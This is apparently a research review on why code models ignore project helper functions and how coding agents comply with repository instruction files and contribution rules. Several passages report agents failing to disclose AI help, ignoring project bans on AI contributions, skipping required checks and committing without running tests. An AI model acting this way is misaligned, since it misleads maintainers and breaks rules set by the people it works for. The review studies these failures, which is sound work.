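Whether models fail to find the relevant code or fail to use it depends mainly on how the code reaches them. With simple word matching, most of the loss comes from search, as the 47-point gap between BM25 and the reference context shows. When a retrieval system has to fit its results into a short prompt, assembling that prompt can lose about two thirds as much as search does. In RepoExec, neither search nor assembly can fail, so the remaining failures are in how the model uses the code.

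The evidence conflicts for agents that explore the repository themselves. In SWE-Explore, better search than Codex's would have prevented some failures, but about four times as many remained even with the reference context. *ContextBench*, however, suggests that GPT-5 and Claude lost more needed lines by never opening them than by dropping them later. The first result counts failed patches, while the second counts lost lines. A patch can succeed despite a missed line, or use every relevant line and still contain a bug.

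None of these studies directly observes whether a model uses the relevant code. Zhang and colleagues infer it from whether the final patch passes the tests, while *ContextBench* relies on the agent's own list. DIR and the reuse rate come closer because they are computed from the code, but they count only names and calls. A more direct test would change one rule in a supplied function, such as whether `is_camel_case` accepts digits, and check whether the new code's behaviour changes too.

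## Why would a model write from the description when the project supplies the answer?

The models tested in RepoExec did not use functions defined just above the one they had to write. Most proposed explanations start from how developers train models, and each predicts failures in somewhat different places.

### Training on nearby text

A language model learns by predicting the next token. The words just before a token usually help predict it far more than anything thousands of tokens earlier, and neighbouring files in the training data are often unrelated. In *Aligning LLMs to Fully Utilize the Cross-file Context in Repository-level Code Completion*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suspect that models therefore learn to rely on nearby text. In a project, though, the function they need may be in another file.

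In one example, the model has to complete `process_data`, which calculates a hash (a number derived from a piece of data) for each item in a list. The prompt is about 16,000 tokens long and includes `_hash_naive`, the project's own function for calculating hashes.

The project's developers called `_hash_naive` on each item and added the result to a running total. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B instead multiplied each item by a power of 31, and aiXcoder-7B multiplied each item by its position in the list.

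Both models made up a formula. Their code looks reasonable, but its hashes won't match those from the project's function.

Li and colleagues tried to correct this with a training method called CoLA. They collected 132,000 examples from 2,000 repositories in Python, Java, C++ and Go, and kept 12,000 for testing. In each example, the model fills a gap in a file. Its input is the code on both sides of the gap and an average of 12,000 tokens from other files. The researchers chose gaps where those files should help, either lines that call a function from another file or passages that resemble code elsewhere in the project.

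Half of the training examples went into ordinary supervised training, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(O_i^* \mid I_i)$$

$I_i$ is the input for the $i$-th of $N$ examples, and $O_i^*$ is the developers' code. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to that code.

The other half went into preference training, which also uses the model's mistakes. The model wrote ten completions for each gap, and the researchers kept up to three wrong ones. This gave them 75,169 combinations of an input $I$, the right code $O^*$ and a wrong completion $O^-$. The loss is:

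$$\mathcal{L}_{RL} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(O^* \mid I)}{\pi_{ref}(O^* \mid I)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(O^- \mid I)}{\pi_{ref}(O^- \mid I)}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of this stage. Each fraction measures how many times as likely a piece of code is now as it was then. $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is a constant (0.9 in this study), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all combinations. At the start both fractions are 1, so the loss is about 0.69. If the line with `_hash_naive` becomes twice as likely and the invented formula half as likely, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.25.

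As a control, Li and colleagues trained another copy of aiXcoder-7B on the same number of tokens from the same repositories, but with the model's original objective.

| Measure (%) | Original model | Control | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python calls to other files, exact match | 62.5 | 61.6 | 69.7 |
| Python passages similar to other code, exact match | 48.6 | 42.9 | 58.2 |
| Python calls with the right function name | 83.4 | – | 94.4 |
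| All languages, exact match | 60.4 | – | 68.0 |
| All languages, exact match, other files removed | 46.1 | – | 53.1 |

The control did no better than the original model on the Python tests, so more code from these repositories was not enough to produce the gain. CoLA also removed about two thirds of the errors in Python function names, but Li and colleagues did not report this measure for the control.

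The last two rows weaken the case that CoLA taught the model to use distant code. Providing the other files raised the model's score by 14.3 percentage points before the training and 14.9 after it. Most of the improvement from training appeared even without the other files. The model's score on HumanEval's standalone functions also rose, from 43.2% to 51.8%. Li and colleagues take these results as a sign that CoLA doesn't harm other skills, but the results also suggest that CoLA mainly made the model better at completing code in general.

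The control can't rule this out because it was not trained on gaps chosen in the same way. A closer control would be trained on gaps that need only the nearby code. The rise in correct function names is harder to explain without better use of other files, but Li and colleagues didn't repeat that measurement with the files removed.

Another result fits poorly with their explanation. Training only on calls to other files lowered the overall score from 60.4% to 52.4%, and training only on similar passages lowered it slightly, to 60.2%. If the model were learning a general habit of looking further away, either kind of example should have helped at least a little. Li and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, or fitting the training examples too closely.

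### Long prompts and code in the middle

A model may find a distant function and still misunderstand it. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2025), which tested these abilities separately, reports that leading models could retrieve a function with over 95% accuracy wherever it stood in a long prompt. Predicting the function's output was much harder. Median accuracy on this task fell by as much as 53% relative to each model's best result as prompts grew longer and the function moved towards the middle. On a more demanding test, the drop reached 93%.

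A model can call `is_camel_case` if it can find the name in the prompt, but it must also understand what the function does to know that "Hello World" fails the check. With long prompts, models may therefore misuse helpers more often than they omit them.

In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Each prompt had 64,000 tokens and included every file that the reference patch changes. With one attempt per issue, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7% and GPT-5-nano solved none. As an agent, GPT-5-nano solved 31%, and its runs mostly stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. Raju and colleagues conclude that agents succeed by splitting the work into short steps.

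The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. An agent can run its code and correct it, whereas a model with a single attempt has to produce a complete patch in the right format. Many of the patches had wrong line numbers or changed files that don't exist. Raju and colleagues also didn't test single attempts with a short prompt, which would have shown how many of these failures were unrelated to length.

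Irrelevant code can itself do harm. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes cases in which extra code distracted the model from the fault or led it to make unnecessary changes. When given broader context for a SymPy bug about comparing zero with a Boolean constant, the model produced a speculative redesign instead of a targeted fix.

RepoExec's prompts averaged only 363 tokens and contained little irrelevant code, so prompt length cannot explain why models left out dependencies. A habit of relying on nearby text cannot explain it either, because the helpers were nearby and the habit should have made models more likely to use them.

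### Stored knowledge that competes with the prompt

A model that has to write `camel_case_to_snake` has probably seen many versions of that conversion in training. This stored knowledge can compete with the project's definition even in a short prompt.

*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) set up such a conflict in three Llama 3 models. Each model first solved a short Python problem, then received the same problem with a statement that a function it had used had been removed from Python.

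| Model size | Still used the "removed" function | Avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 94.9% | 5.1% |
| 3 billion | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| 8 billion | 82.6% | 17.4% |

Naming a replacement function that worked identically helped only somewhat. The largest model switched fully to the new function in 26% of its answers and used both functions in another 14%.

These statements were false, and Python is unlikely to drop a common function, so following them would not always have been sensible. All three models are also small and old by current standards. Still, the experiment shows that a model can fail to use information in its prompt even when that information is only a sentence or two long.

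Bae and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict inside the models by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether an answer would follow stored knowledge or the prompt. On code problems, the probe was almost always right in the later layers. A probe trained on questions about capital cities and Olympic winners reached 80.65% on code, but only in one layer of the largest model. In most layers it did no better than chance, so there is little evidence of a conflict signal that works across subjects.

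The researchers shifted this activity in the direction that should favour the prompt, but the effect was modest. On two sets of code problems, the largest model then followed the prompt in 10.5% and 5.7% of the cases where it had not done so before. The probe shows that information about the conflict is present, but these low rates leave open whether that information determines the answer.

Real software updates create more believable conflicts. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 older models on 270 changes to Python libraries released after December 2023, which they took as the end of the models' training data. When the models were given only a short note about the change, 74.64% of the code examples adopted at least part of it, and 42.55% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%, so missing details caused many of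 the earlier failures.

When the models didn't adopt a change, they used the old version in only 16.4% of cases and left out the changed function in 42.1%. In some of those omissions, the model may also have fallen back on a different method it learned in training. But 97 of the 270 changes introduced new functions, which had no old version for the model to use instead.

Private libraries are a useful check, because a model should have no stored knowledge of them. In *Learning from Execution* (2026), every model's pass@1 stayed below 60% even with exactly the right documentation. One answer called `ndx.average`, which the documentation did not contain. The model may have carried the name over from NumPy, a popular public library with an `average` function. Competition from stored knowledge is unlikely to explain all of these failures, though, because documentation often doesn't show how to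 combine functions for a particular task.

### When does the prompt win?

Newer models usually accept what a document says, at least on factual questions. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models false statements, such as the wrong director for a film, then asked them about the same facts. The paper distinguishes three situations: the model sees only the document, it has already committed to its own answer, or the instructions tell it which source to use.

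| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document | GPT-5.5 followed the document |
|---|---|---|
| Document only | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Model had already given its own answer | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| Instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% |

Once a model had given its own answer, how well known the fact was affected whether the model switched to the document's answer. GPT-5.5 switched for 94.6% of the obscure facts but only 71.0% of the well-known ones. The instruction had a much larger effect than either answering first or how well known the fact was.

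If this carries over to code, models should be most likely to ignore a project's definition when the task has a common solution and nothing in the prompt gives the project priority. `camel_case_to_snake` is one such case. An agent that drafts its own check before opening `validation.py` would also resemble a model that has already answered.

A false document contradicts what the model learned in training, so the model can give only one of the two answers. A project's helper, however, is just one way to write the code, so the model can write something else without rejecting anything in the prompt. The 99% figure therefore doesn't predict how often a current model will call a helper it has been shown.

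### Remembered repositories

Models may also have memorized the project itself. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named the correct file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. For issues from seven other popular projects, the ten models scored between 46% and 56% in the paper's chart, although its abstract gives a maximum of 53%.

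Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember particular benchmark tasks and are also unusually familiar with the benchmark's repositories. Their data support the first claim better than the second, since the ten models averaged 50% on newer issues from the same repositories, the same as on the other projects.

In a different test, the models saw only the code before each passage changed by the reference patch. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of the tasks. Some of these passages may have been short and easy to predict, and Liang and colleagues did not run this test on other benchmarks for comparison.

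*Schrödinger's Code Repository*, which found lower pass rates on disguised repositories, has more evidence about the cause. Renaming the project's files, modules and functions alone lowered pass@1 by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points in the three models tested this way. Rewording the issue made little difference. On 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, the full disguise did not change that model's pass rate, which makes it less likely that the disguised code was just harder to work with. But the model solved only 19 of these tasks (17.27%). A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, which could easily be missed by chance.

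Recall also occurs in much newer models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents rebuild 186 public projects from a specification, then measured what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also appeared in the original. The overlap for Claude Fable 5 reached 98% and exceeded 50% in 30 tasks, compared with only two tasks for Claude Sonnet 5. *SWE Atlas* (2026), by contrast, compared passing solutions with the original code on refactoring and test-writing tasks and found too little overlap for word-for-word recall. Experts had rewritten that benchmark's task descriptions, which may have made recall less likely.

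However, remembering a repository is a poor explanation for ignoring its helpers. A model that remembered the developers' version of `camel_case_to_snake` would call all four dependencies and get a perfect DIR, even if it had taken nothing from the prompt. Memory should therefore make models look better at using project context than they are, unless the project has changed since the version they remember.

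Familiarity with a repository may lead agents to read less of it. On one Django issue, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in a disguised version, and produced the same patch both times. An agent that can go straight to the right file has fewer chances to find a useful helper elsewhere.

There is little evidence that memorization determines how much models gain from better context. In *The Recall Trap* (2026), the effect of removing duplicates from retrieved code was almost unrelated to a repository's popularity on GitHub. But all the repositories were popular, so the models may have memorized code from all of them.

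### Rewards for passing tests

Developers also train coding models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, and training makes the behaviour in the more successful attempts more likely. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for passing all the tests as a "standard recipe" for training software agents.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, point out that this reward treats all passing attempts alike. In their setup, the credit for attempt $i$ is

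$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails, and $\bar{R}$ is the average over all attempts at the task. Suppose two of eight attempts at `camel_case_to_snake` pass. One calls `is_camel_case`, and the other contains a private copy of the same rule. The average is 0.25, so both receive a credit of 0.75 and each failed attempt receives −0.25. Nothing in the reward favours calling the helper.

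This may make models reuse less code, but that is still a hypothesis. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, looked at models that score code for readability and maintainability. It found no well-documented study that used such a model as the reward in reinforcement learning and then measured those qualities independently.

Dong and colleagues propose a method that comes close to a test. A model ranks the passing attempts by five criteria, including consistency with the project's conventions, and some credit moves from lower-ranked attempts to higher-ranked ones. If the attempt with the private copy counted half as much as the other, the credits in the example would become 1.0 and 0.5, with the same total as before. Compared with test-only rewards, this method improved pass rates later in training and shortened the agents' runs. But those results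 don't show whether the agents reused more code, and because the five criteria were applied together, the effect of each is unknown.

Test-only rewards can't be the whole cause, because RepoExec's base models had no such training and still left out at least about two fifths of the dependencies. Tests also reward reuse when a helper contains an unusual rule, since an attempt that guesses the rule will often fail. The hypothesis is most plausible for duplicates that work, like those that Ma and colleagues found building up in RepoReuse while pass rates barely moved.

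### Which explanation has the best evidence?

Competition from stored knowledge is the best-supported explanation for why models fail to use code that is in the prompt. Bae and colleagues tested models on short prompts that deliberately contradicted their stored knowledge, and the models mostly answered from stored knowledge anyway. The main weakness of this evidence is that the models were small and the statements in the prompts were implausible.

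Length and position come next. They clearly matter in long prompts but not in short ones. Training on nearby text is a plausible cause, but CoLA made gains without the other files, so the role of this training is uncertain. The hypothesis about test-only rewards has a clear mechanism but has not been tested directly. Remembered repositories come last. Good evidence shows that models remember them, but a remembered solution would normally include the project's own functions.

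A single experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would write a new, unpublished project, count how often a model replaces a helper with its own code, and then change one condition at a time:

| Change | Cause supported if the model replaces the helper more often |
|---|---|
| Move the helper further from the gap, with the prompt's length fixed | Training on nearby text, or the helper's position |
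| Add unrelated code, with the helper still next to the gap | Length or distraction |
| Give the helper a rule that differs from the common solution | Stored knowledge |
| Train the same model further with test-only rewards | Rewards for passing tests |

Remembered repositories can play no part in an unpublished project, so running the same tasks in a comparable public one would show their effect.

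For prompts as short as RepoExec's, giving the helper an unusual rule would be the most informative change. If models replaced helpers that follow an ordinary rule just as often as helpers that follow an unusual one, competition from stored knowledge would no longer be the best explanation.

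## Do coding agents follow the project's written rules?

A project's written rules are instructions, unlike the helper functions in RepoExec's prompts. For example, a project may require contributors to add an entry to its changelog (the list of changes in each version). Maintainers in METR's study rejected working patches for reasons that included breaches of written contribution rules.

### How the rules reach the agent

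Projects keep their rules mainly in contribution guidelines and instruction files. Contribution guidelines, often in a file called CONTRIBUTING.md or on a documentation website, are written for human contributors. An agent sees them only if it opens them or someone puts them in its prompt. Instruction files are written for agents, and the harness normally loads them at the start of a session. According to *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, while the harnesses Kilo and Droid read AGENTS.md.

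Once loaded, the rules are ordinary text alongside the task and the code. Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, points out that nothing in the agent checks whether it has followed the rules.

Instruction files have spread quickly. Sharma counted 1.4 million AGENTS.md files in public GitHub repositories on 27 November 2026, about 70 times as many as in August 2025. Large projects often have several. 719,000 repositories had one in their top folder. There were also 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files. Of the 100 repositories with the most stars, 52 had an instruction file.

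### One rule in four wordings

The simplest test uses one rule that no model would follow by accident. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) told agents to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function they added or changed. The researchers put this rule at the end of real instruction files in 86 tasks and ran each task three times for each wording of the rule. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

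| Model (harness) | Direct order | Order with a reason | "If you add or modify…" | "Never add or modify… without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (Qwen Code) | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (Qwen Code) | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The rule takes no skill to follow, and the agent doesn't have to search for it, but Claude Opus 5 still broke it in more than a fifth of the sessions that used its best wording. The two open-weight models nearly always broke it, but they ran only in Qwen Code, so the harness may be part of the cause.

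All four sentences give the same instruction, yet Sonnet 5's compliance ranged from 17.3% to 71.6%. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence of each kind, so the differences may come from those particular sentences. The comment also does not help complete the task, and agents may follow rules more carefully when they affect whether the code works.

### SWE-CC: 823 rules from project documentation

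Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of rules in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, using a benchmark called SWE-CC. They had Claude Opus 5 split the contributor documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified into 1,759 individual rules, then kept the 823 that were mandatory and could be checked by a program.

Each check first tests whether the rule applies to a run, then whether the agent followed it. SymPy, for example, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. The rule applies if the agent makes a commit, and a first line of 93 characters breaks it.

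Four models, each in two harnesses, had to fix the code for the benchmark's 500 issues, commit their changes and write pull requests. About 23 rules applied in an average run. In one condition, the prompt included the location of the guidelines and an instruction to consult them before starting. In the other, the agent had a local file with all the project's rules and an instruction to read it.

| Average of four models (%) | Location of the guidelines | All rules in a local file |
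|---|---|---|
| Applicable rules kept, mini-SWE-agent | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| Applicable rules kept, OpenHands | 58.2 | 67.0 |
| Issues solved, mini-SWE-agent | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| Issues solved, OpenHands | 83.9 | 83.1 |

The agents broke 43.1% of the applicable rules when they had to look them up. Supplying the rules raised compliance by an average of 8.75 percentage points, but the agents still broke about a third of them.

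Agents tried to fetch the guidelines in 28.9% of runs and obtained some of the text in only 12.6%, partly because the harness cut off long output. The rate of attempts varied widely by model. In OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2.8%.

Since so few runs retrieved any rules, most of the compliance in the first condition must have come from habit or from what the models remembered about these well-known projects. The results by type of rule fit this account. These are the figures for OpenHands:

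| Type of rule | Kept with the location only (%) | Kept with the local file (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| Specialized changes | 72.8 | 69.3 |
| Tests and test style | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Git and commit messages | 63.4 | 90.1 |
| Documentation and docstrings | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Code quality checks | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Pull request and release details | 39.6 | 58.9 |
| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6 | 30.7 |

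Supplying the style rules changed little because models already write code in the usual style. Commit message rules are harder to guess because they vary by project. For example, Django requires an issue number and Flask forbids one. Supplying the local file raised compliance with commit message rules by almost 27 points.

Agents complied least with rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as a duty to disclose which tools helped, even when they had the rules. In OpenHands, agents opened the file with the rules in more than 90% of runs, so failure to open it can't be the cause.

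Two reviewers examined 150 of the checks and accepted 87.2%, so some of the recorded breaches are probably mistakes. The four models were also not the strongest available. But the benchmark detects breaches that can't be seen from the patch alone. In runs that solved the issue, half of the breaches occurred while the agent was working, for example when it committed code without first running the tests.

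### Rules about AI contributions

The agents in SWE-CC were told to look for the rules. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested agents without this instruction on 106 issues from 49 repositories with rules on AI contributions. Some of these projects ban such contributions, some require disclosure, and some require certain checks before submission.

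When the harness did not load the rule automatically, the agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs. Of the 248 breaches in these runs, 242 occurred in runs where the agent never opened the file.

The researchers then repeated the tasks with the exact rule quoted in the instruction file. Each cell shows compliance before and after this change.

| Agent | Disclose AI help | Run the required checks | Respect a ban |
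|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 23% → 20% | 54% → 46% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 17% → 60% | 4% → 8% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 40% → 76% | 92% → 92% | 0% → 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 37% → 77% | 42% → 42% | 0% → 0% |

Quoting the rule in the prompt greatly increased disclosure for three of the four agents but had almost no effect on compliance with the other two kinds of rule. Each figure is based on 30 runs or fewer, so small changes mean little. Still, GPT-5.3-Codex hardly ever ran the required checks even with the rule in its prompt, so it failed to act on the rule rather than to find it.

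The zeros for bans should be interpreted carefully because obeying the ban meant refusing the user's request for a fix. The agent also worked in a sandbox, where its commits and a written pull request description stood in for an actual submission. It could reasonably prepare the patch and let the user decide whether to submit it, but it should then have told the user about the ban.

### Rules in real projects

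In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied how agents treat a project's own instruction file in everyday work, which benchmarks can't show. They examined 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 repositories and linked each commit to the version of the instruction file in force at the time.

A language model extracted the instructions from these files, and the researchers kept 6,552 that were explicit and called for a concrete action that would leave evidence in the changed files. Another model wrote ten candidate checking programs for each instruction, along with invented examples of commits that followed or broke it. The researchers accepted a program if it classified at least two pairs of examples correctly and its results largely matched those of another program. This left 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 applied to at least one real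 commit.

On average, the agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but few instructions were near that average. The agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, never followed 37.3%, and followed the other 8.3% some of the time.

Small samples explain some of this split. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and about a quarter applied to just one, where the only possible scores are 0% and 100%. But when Voria and colleagues limited the analysis to instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

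Faulty checks could also produce this pattern, and checking more commits would not fix the problem. In a manual review of 94 accepted checking programs, only 71.3% implemented their instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a literal requirement. If a rule asks for descriptive test names and gives `test_login` as an example, a program that requires `test_login` will fail nearly every commit, even if the names are descriptive. Other programs pass almost everything. The split therefore probably reflects the checks to some extent, as well as the agents' behaviour. A rule that agents never follow may also be out of date.

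The rates for the types with at least 40 tested instructions were:

| Type of instruction | Instructions tested | Average compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the project | 62 | 69.9 |
| Building only | 48 | 67.5 |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6 |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2 |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3 |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2 |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2 |
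| Development process | 50 | 34.0 |

Only the gap between implementation details and testing remained statistically significant when the researchers required more commits per instruction. The low figure for development process is based on few instructions, but it is consistent with the trouble agents had with workflow rules in SWE-CC. The study also missed many such rules, because running a code checker, for example, leaves no trace in the files.

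Average compliance was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code remained in the stricter samples. But it doesn't show that Copilot is better at following instructions, because each agent worked in different repositories with different instructions.

### Which rules fail most often?

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules in the task itself, so agents don't have to search for them. The benchmark has 358 tasks, each with about eight rules about the whole process, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it or changing only certain folders. Averaged over seven models in two harnesses, compliance was 72.4% for rules about dependencies, 66.6% for limits on what the agent may change, 50.1% for workflow rules and 41.0% for rules about reporting the work.

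An agent can often respect a limit by doing less, but to follow a workflow rule it must take an extra step at the right moment. It writes the final report when the code may already be finished.

ANCHOR also links some rules to each other. Agents satisfied 58.1% of the links that required two or more things together, but only 46.7% of those that also required a certain order, so order seems to add its own difficulty. The comparison is not exact, because the links involve different rules and the judging model's verdicts were less consistent with human reviewers' verdicts on the harder links, including those about order.

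Long lists are hard to satisfy completely even for an agent that keeps most rules. If each of $n$ rules had the same independent chance $p$ of being kept, the chance of keeping them all would be

$$P(\text{all kept}) = p^n$$

Ding and colleagues tested eight models on 217 tasks. Each task had an average of 33 checks, drawn from the user's request, the harness's instructions, the project's files and other sources. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.6% of the checks overall and passed every check in 28.1% of tasks, where the formula predicts fewer than 1%. In ANCHOR, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, followed 70.1% of individual rules and passed every item in 19.0% of tasks, where the formula predicts about 3%.

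The failures therefore cluster in certain tasks. A longer list of rules would lower the score for complete success even if agents were just as careful, so these low scores don't show that agents become careless when they have many rules. ANCHOR's score is also slightly too harsh, because an agent that correctly gives priority to one of two conflicting rules still loses the point for the other.

Most models in OctoBench achieved complete success less often in longer sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 was the exception. Longer sessions may also involve harder tasks, so length itself may not be the cause.

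*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 121 tasks and 160 rules or conventions from six Python projects. The researchers ran three small models with no guidance beyond the task and the repository. Compliance was 88% to 96% for requirements about how the code behaves, but 25% to 34% for contribution requirements such as tests, documentation and changelog entries. For requirements that the task description didn't state, it was 43% to 52%.

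In one task, Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. It wrote tests, updated the docstring and passed all 171 functional checks, but left out the changelog entry that the contribution guide requires.

Another expectation appeared only in the code of Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. When its encoder rejects a text because of certain invalid characters, the existing function repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to encode text in chunks but left out the repair. Its code passed all 18 functional checks. No document said that new code must include the repair, so the agent had to infer this from the existing function.

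He and colleagues also built RepoNorm, a tool that collects such expectations before any task begins and gives them to the agent with the evidence for each. It raised compliance with contribution requirements from 33.8% to 49.2% for DeepSeek and from 25.3% to 33.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both models still failed to meet more than half of these requirements, similar to the result of supplying the rules in SWE-CC.

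### Do instruction files help agents solve tasks?

Many developers write instruction files hoping to get more working code from coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the files help, using four agents and two sets of tasks. The first set was 300 tasks from SWE-bench, with instruction files written by the agents' models. The second was 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known repositories whose developers had written their own files.

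| Instruction file | Average change in success | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, SWE-bench | −0.5% | +20% |
| Written by a model, new tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers, new tasks | +2.4% | about +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. The agents cost more to run with a file because they ran more tests, searched more and read more files. Overviews of the repository didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner.

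The files can still be useful. A file can get an agent to write a changelog entry or use the right naming style without changing a score that depends only on tests.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. It compares three conditions: no file, the full file in the prompt, and a set of pages that the agent could open when needed. In that order, Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%.

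The experiment had only 17 tasks from three repositories, and most were either always or never solved. By Khatri's calculation, it would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, and the larger experiment is better evidence. The most useful part of Khatri's study is its closer look at the near misses. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired but wrote code that reacted only after a failure. Khatri attributes such errors to poor engineering choices rather than missing facts about the project, which would explain why the file didn't help.

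The files can also save work. The instruction file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt. It also finished about 23% sooner with the file. These results come from five tasks and could be due to chance, but they suggest that a file's effect on the agent's workload depends on what the file contains.

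### Why the studies seem to disagree

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents follow instruction files well, while Dang and colleagues report that agents break 43.1% of the rules, but the two groups measured quite different things.

| Study | How the agent got the rules | Number of rules | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Loaded automatically | A whole file, 641 words on average | Use of tools named in the file | Far more use when named |
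| Tsuchida and colleagues | Loaded automatically | One tested rule in a real file | Sessions with no breach | 0% to 78% |
| Voria and colleagues | Normally loaded automatically | About 24 candidate instructions per file | Commits that kept each instruction | 59.8% on average |
| Zhu and colleagues | In the task | About 8 | Single rules kept | 70.1% for the best system |
| Dang and colleagues | By looking them up | About 23 that applied | Applicable rules kept | 56.9% |
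| Dang and colleagues | In a local file | About 23 that applied | Applicable rules kept | 65.7% |

The most important difference between the studies is what they counted. The evidence for "well followed" is that agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file named it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. That is a large effect, although some of it may arise because the projects whose files name uv are the ones that rely on it. But the figure measures use of one tool, not how often agents comply with the file's rules. An agent that used uv once and ignored every rule about documentation and commit messages would still add to the evidence that agents follow the file.

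An instruction to use a named tool is also easy to follow. The agent has to run the project's code somehow, and the file gives it a command that works. But many of SWE-CC's rules require something the agent could leave out and still fix the bug.

Whether agents are given the rules or have to find them explains a smaller part of the gap. Agents in the ETH Zurich experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues had the file in their context from the start, while those in SWE-CC had to look for the rules and usually didn't. But giving agents the rules in SWE-CC recovered only 8.75 of the 43.1 percentage points.

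The number of rules may matter too, but the evidence is indirect. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed their help in more than three quarters of runs when the instruction file quoted the one rule requiring it. In SWE-CC, where the file contained up to 167 rules, compliance with the rules about AI was about 30%. The two studies used different models and judged compliance differently, so the number of rules may not explain the gap. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which neither the length of the instruction file nor the position of the rule changed compliance.

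## What do models do when the project's sources disagree?

Agents often break current project rules, but they can also follow outdated ones. Suppose a team replaces `print` with Python's logging tools throughout its code but leaves the line "Use print() for progress messages" in CLAUDE.md. The next agent that writes a progress message must choose between following the file and matching the code.

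### Forty projects with an outdated instruction file

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files contradicted their code. Each project had three to eight modules, working tests and a request for a new feature. The feature required four or five choices between two conventions, such as `print` or logging. For each choice, the existing code consistently used one convention, and the instruction file had a rule requiring the other. The request described only what the feature should do.

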